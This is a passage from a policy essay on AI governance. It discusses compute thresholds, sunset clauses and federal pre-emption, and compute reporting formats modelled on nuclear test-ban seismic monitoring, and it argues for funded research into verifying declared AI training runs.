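Adjustable thresholds, like the EU's, let officials keep a rule useful without returning to the legislature. Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to follow the leading developers should rise as their training runs grow. One meant to catch a fixed ability, such as help with a biological weapon, should fall as better algorithms reduce the compute needed. A law should therefore state what its threshold is for. Otherwise officials will probably hear mostly from companies that want it raised.

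Sunset dates force legislators to review a rule, but they also let opponents end it by doing nothing. The Defense Production Act's repeated sunset dates make it a poor basis for a reporting duty that has to run every quarter. A sunset date makes more sense for federal pre-emption, because it lets states act again if the federal rule proves too weak, as the three-year limit in Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would have done.

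Shared formats let governments compare and reuse each other's data. The test-ban experts agreed that each monitoring station would routinely send a few numbers about every signal it detected, such as the arrival time and strength, and send the full recording only when someone asked about a particular event. Compute operators could likewise report chip counts, TPP, dates and locations every quarter, and keep job logs for officials who had a specific question. If Malaysia, the European Union and the United States used the same short form, a later treaty body could combine their figures from the start.

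Funded research has the best record of the four. The Seismological Society of America's *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification* credits Project Vela Uniform, started by the Eisenhower administration, with the technical basis for all American test-ban negotiations. Before that program, officials had only one contained underground test from which to judge what seismology could do. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected the test no more than 400 kilometers away, then corrected the figure to 3,700. Richards and Zavales estimate that if governments had built the monitoring network proposed in 1958, it would have performed about ten times better than the United States required in 1963.

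Today's estimates of how well AI training can be verified also rest on a few small experiments, and they could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Petrie and colleagues want funded work on their enclosures to begin as soon as possible, and that work doesn't require a treaty. Soviet and American scientists took part in the test-ban expert group, which started work 18 years before the negotiations that produced the comprehensive treaty. The dialogue the United States and China agreed to in September could set up a similar group to test chip counting and the re-running of declared training.
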